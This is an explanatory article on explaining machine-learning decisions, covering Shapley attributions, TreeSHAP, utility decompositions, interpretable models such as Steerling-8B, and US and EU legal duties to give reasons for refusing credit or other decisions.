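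| Agents known only by actions | States and actions | A surrogate tree | Does the tree agree in this state? | Right action, wrong reason |
| Language models behind an interface | Text | Ask for reasons, then edit the prompt | Repeat runs, with a harmless edit as control | A sensible reason hides another influence |
| Reward models | One score per answer | Edit one quality and score again | Make the same edit to many answers | Mistaking length for quality |
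| Planners with several costs | Costs and weights | Show the best plan for each rival aim | Confirm that the rival plans are feasible | Reading a few alternatives as all of them |

The person's question can override the table. An applicant who asks what to change needs a counterfactual, whatever type of model refused them.

### Pixels, words and rankings

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels. Hiding one rarely changes the output, because its neighbours carry almost the same information, so testing pixels one at a time would suggest that none of them matters. Hiding a region of a thousand pixels can remove a whole ear or wheel. Regions of that size divide the photograph into about fifty parts, which are few enough to sample properly and to describe in words. Long documents should be handled the same way, with phrases or sentences as the units.

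The grouping affects the Shapley values as well as the effort. Suppose a classifier gives 1 if a sentence contains three particular words and 0 if any is missing. Each word has a Shapley value of 1/3. If the explainer treats two of the words as one phrase, the phrase and the remaining word each get 1/2, although the two words together had 2/3 before. It is best to choose the units before seeing any results, since an explainer who tries several groupings can pick the one that gives the most appealing explanation.

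Even when a map of regions correctly highlights a traffic light, it doesn't show whether the model responded to the light's colour, shape or position. The same problem affects agents that see through a camera. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) reports the view that such maps are insufficient for explaining agents because the conclusions people draw from them are highly subjective. An explainer who suspects from the map that colour mattered can test this by recolouring the light and querying the model again.

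With rankers, the common mistake is to explain one item's score when the question is why it ranked above another. Suppose a film recommender adds 0.3 to every film's score for users under 25. For these users, age may be the largest attribution for the top film, but it can't explain why that film beat the second one, because both got the same 0.3. The explainer should attribute the difference between the two scores, in which the shared amount cancels. Some recommenders also rearrange the list after scoring, for example to avoid showing five films from one studio in a row. A film's place then depends on the other films, and the explainer can detect this only by making an edit and rerunning the whole list.

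Reward models give a single score to a whole answer, and many of their features have no names. A direct way to test the effect of length is to lengthen an answer without adding information and see whether its score rises. One edited answer proves little, since the extra sentences may have been unusually good or bad, but making the same edit to a hundred answers gives a usable estimate of how much length affects the score.

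### Exact Shapley values for trees

For most models, an explainer can only estimate Shapley values. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes that exact computation is generally feasible only for models with structure that an algorithm can exploit, such as linear models, Gaussian processes and decision trees. Trees matter most in practice because banks, insurers and hospitals keep much of their data in tables, and tree ensembles do well on tabular data.

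An ensemble's output is a sum over its trees, and each tree's output comes from one leaf. Whether a case reaches a given leaf depends only on the inputs tested on the path to it, perhaps six out of two hundred. The algorithm can therefore compute each leaf's share of the attributions from those few inputs and add up the shares, without considering subsets of all two hundred.

Sarpong and Commey give the running time of TreeSHAP, the best-known algorithm of this kind, as $O(TLD^2)$ for $T$ trees with $L$ leaves and depth $D$. For 500 trees with 64 leaves each and a depth of 6, $TLD^2$ is about 1.2 million, which a laptop handles almost at once. They also mention that if a model changes so that it relies more on an input, the input's Shapley value never falls, whereas the "gain" score that some explainers use to measure importance in trees can fall.

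"Exact" means that the algorithm makes no sampling error. It still needs a rule for handling hidden inputs, and TreeSHAP's two versions use different rules. The interventional version uses background data, and the path-dependent version needs none. As *QuadraSHAP* (2026) describes it, the path-dependent version follows the case's own value at each split on a known input, and at a split on a hidden input it averages the two branches, weighted by how many training cases went each way.

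This second approach has an odd consequence. In a hypothetical city, half the people live in the north, where 80% have high incomes, and half live in the south, where 20% do. A tree splits on postcode first, then on income in both branches, and approves exactly the applicants with high incomes, so postcode never changes a decision. The attributions for an approved northern applicant are as follows.

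| | Postcode | Income | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Path-dependent | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

When only the postcode is known, the path-dependent version follows the northern branch, where 80% of training cases were approved, compared with 50% overall. The postcode therefore gets 0.30 if it is added before income and zero if it is added after, which averages to 0.15. A tree that split only on income would make the same decisions but give the postcode a path-dependent attribution of zero. Random forests often contain such redundant splits because training considers only a random selection of the inputs at each split.

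Such splits are a further reason to prefer the interventional version for a rationale. The computation it requires used to grow with the number of cases multiplied by the number of background rows. According to *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025), PLTreeShap made it grow with their sum instead. For 10,000 applicants and 1,000 background rows, the product is 10 million and the sum is 11,000.

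*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) mentions the practice of training a tree ensemble as a surrogate for another model and running TreeSHAP on the surrogate. The resulting values are exact only for the surrogate.

### Reasons about aims and reasons about inputs

Tree algorithms remove the sampling error, but their output is still a list of inputs. A utility decomposition can give a reason that refers to an aim, such as that a robot took the long way round to avoid collisions. An attribution for the same choice might show that the width of a corridor contributed most, and the user would have to guess why width matters. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) puts methods that explain an agent's reward and methods that explain its response to the state in separate categories. The distinction is hard to see in the example of the flats, because price is both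 an input and something tenants care about.

Neither kind of reason replaces the other, but an explainer can combine them. If an agent has a separate value for crashing, Shapley values for that component show which inputs made a crash seem likely. Milani and colleagues propose tracing each component back to the training experiences that shaped it, so that a developer knows what to correct.

The techniques also require work at different times. Decomposition takes more work while people build the system, since they have to agree on criteria, set weights or train a separate value for each reward. Explaining a decision afterwards takes a subtraction. Model-agnostic methods add no work during building, but at 2,000 queries per explanation, a lender that refuses 100,000 people a year needs 200 million model calls to explain every refusal. That is manageable with a small network, but a model that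 takes one second per call would need more than six years on a single machine.

A decomposition gives the same result every time, whereas sampled attributions vary between runs. Retraining the model can change both. For example, if two criteria nearly always rise and fall together, refitting a scorecard to new data may shift weight from one to the other while barely changing its predictions.

The most serious loss is probably the ability to object. If a planner treats one collision as equal to 12.5 minutes of delay, a hospital manager can object that this is far too low. The operator can then change the number, and everyone can see which routes change as a result. Nobody chose an attribution of +0.15, and a lender can't adjust it directly. If an applicant objects that the postcode counted for too much, the lender has to retrain the model and explain the decision again. Revealed weights fall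 between the two, since people can dispute them as a description of the model's policy, but changing them doesn't change the model.

### When a decomposition misleads

Even when a score is an exact sum of its parts, an explanation that lists those parts can be false if their names are misleading. Suppose a scorecard has a part called "reliability", computed from how often someone has moved house. An applicant who reads "you lost 20 points for reliability" will think of missed payments. The remedy is to list the raw inputs behind each part and change them one at a time to check whether the part responds as its name suggests.

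The explanation also depends on how designers divide up the parts. Flat A's lead of 0.15 on price outweighed its deficit of 0.12 on space. If the designers had split price into rent (+0.08) and deposit (+0.07), the total and the choice would have been the same, but the largest single difference would have been the deficit on space, and the shortest sufficient explanation would have needed two reasons instead of one.

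The learned parts of a decomposition can also make wrong predictions, as when the grid-world agent's separate estimates predicted that it would get both gold and treasure. A decomposition therefore needs checking as much as an attribution does, but it is easier to check because its predictions can be compared with the outcome.

### Building an interpretable model instead

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues against explaining black boxes at all when the stakes are high. Rudin reasons that an explanation can't match a black box everywhere, because it would then be the same model and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader doesn't know which cases those are.

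Rudin also disputes that black boxes are much more accurate on tabular data with meaningful inputs. Many models usually fit such data about equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple. In the best-known example, a list of three short rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted whether someone would be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that can draw on more than 130 items of information.

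The argument from mismatch is strong against surrogate models, which stand in for the whole black box. It is weaker against a verified counterfactual, which makes one claim about one case and can be exactly true. Many people who need an explanation have no say in which model a company uses, so advice to build a different one doesn't help them. A simple model also doesn't guarantee understanding. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate New York apartment prices with a model's help. Those who saw a transparent model with few inputs were better at predicting its output, but seeing the model's workings made people worse at noticing when it made a large mistake.

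The evidence on accuracy for tabular data mostly favours Rudin. The explainable boosting machine, developed at Microsoft, is an additive model with one curve per input and a limited number of curves for pairs of inputs. Its developers measured how well it separated two classes in several datasets, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For predicting high incomes, it and XGBoost, a popular tree ensemble, both scored about 0.93, while logistic regression scored about 0.91. For detecting card fraud, all three scored about 0.98.

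In 2015, Caruana and colleagues trained an earlier model of the same family on data from pneumonia patients, and it learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals gave patients with asthma more intensive care, but a hospital that sent such patients home on this basis would have endangered them. The model's readable curves let doctors see the asthma term and remove it. A neural network trained on the same data could have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing.

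The gap may be widening again for small tables. TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on millions of artificial tables, outperformed carefully tuned tree ensembles on datasets of up to 10,000 rows (Hollmann et al., 2025). General rankings can't show which model is better for a particular lender, but the lender can train both kinds and compare them. If the black box gets an extra 0.5% of 100,000 applications right, the lender gains 500 correct decisions but gives up exact reasons for all 100,000.

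Text used to look like a clear case for black boxes, since single words mean little on their own. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, challenge this with Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Just before the output, its designers inserted a layer that represents the text as a combination of concepts with names. In simplified form, the model's internal state is $h = \sum_k a_k e_k + r$, where $a_k$ is the strength of concept $k$, $e_k$ is its direction, and $r$ is whatever the named concepts don't capture. The score of a possible next word $y$ is then

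$$\ell_y = \sum_k a_k\, e_k^{\top} W_y + r^{\top} W_y,$$

where $W_y$ holds the output weights for that word. This has the same form as the weighted score for the flats, with concepts in place of price and space.

The concepts came from a pipeline that extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained another model to label over a trillion tokens with those concepts. The model being explained was also trained on text with parts hidden at random, so hiding a word doesn't give it an unfamiliar input, as covering part of an image with a grey patch or deleting a word can with other models.

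In scaling experiments across a thousandfold range of computing power, the concept layer caused a small, constant loss of efficiency. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the concept layer from the effect of less training, so the scaling experiments are better evidence, though they cover models far smaller than the strongest ones in use. The names of the concepts also need checking, and the network that computes each concept's strength is as opaque as any other.

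### What the law asks for in the United States

Legal duties apply whether or not a model is interpretable. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the principal reasons a lender gives for refusing credit to be specific, and "You didn't reach the required score" is not specific enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help.

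The commentary suggests, but doesn't require, choosing the reasons by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark. Suppose those applicants average 30 points for income, 25 for payment history and 20 for length of employment, and the refused applicant has 22, 24 and 8. The shortfalls are 8, 1 and 12, so the principal reasons are length of employment and income. For an additive scorecard, these shortfalls are exactly the interventional Shapley values with the sign reversed, using the narrowly approved applicants as background data. The commentary also accepts comparison with the average of all applicants, which makes all applicants the background data.

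A lender with a neural network can compute Shapley values against the same group, but interactions between features make "principal reason" ambiguous. For example, if a lender requires both a steady income and a good credit history, listing only one would mislead an applicant who has neither.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, took the position in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders must give specific reasons even if their algorithm is too complex for them to identify any. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024), it said that lenders may not rely on the checklist of reasons on its sample forms when the true reason isn't listed. The agency withdrew the 2022 circular in May 2025. This removed its guidance on how to read the rule, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from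 the statute and the regulation.

The CFPB has since changed Regulation B. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three changes that took effect on 21 July 2026, none of which concerns the reasons for refusal. However, one removes the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking rule could be unlawful because it mainly harmed a protected group. An accurate rationale that reveals heavy reliance on the postcode is therefore less useful to an applicant under this regulation than before. The NCLC, a consumer-law centre, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) that the changes gut the agency's enforcement of fair lending.

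### What the law asks for in the European Union

The main European authority is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had judged her not creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". But the information it sent her suggested her credit standing was very good.

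The Court held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in her position a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The word "actually" means the explanation must be faithful, so a plausible account of how credit scoring generally works would not be enough. The company also had to explain why the real result differed from the one it had sent her.

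An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the company to disclose its formula, the value it gave the woman it had scored on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice decided that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step counts as an explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible. A model's complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. Even an exact utility decomposition therefore has to be put into words the person can follow.

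The ruling also suggests that a national court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, and it gives companies with black-box models a practical way to comply. But a counterfactual such as "With an income of €43,000 you would have been accepted" isn't sufficient, because the Court requires that the person can also understand which other data the model used.

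Companies can't refuse simply by pointing to trade secrets. They must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests case by case. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 86*, the right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision significantly affects a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. These systems include many of those used in employment, education and access to essential services.

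The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the rules that classify these systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027, but neither changed nor postponed Article 86. As of late 2026, the right is therefore formally in force, but the rules that determine which systems it covers do not yet apply, and it is doubtful whether anyone can use it before December 2027. Systems already on the market by 2 December 2027 fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

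Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, predicts that it will remain secondary to the GDPR. It could matter most where a person makes the final decision, because the GDPR right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), argues that the standard from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* should also apply to Article 86, and calls for guidelines that would have companies explain decisions without being asked.

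An explanation of the model alone wouldn't satisfy Article 86, since the person is also entitled to know what part the model played in the decision. Suppose a recruiter's software ranks a candidate 40th of 60 and the recruiter reads only the first 20 applications. The candidate would need to be told that nobody read the application, as well as which inputs lowered the score.
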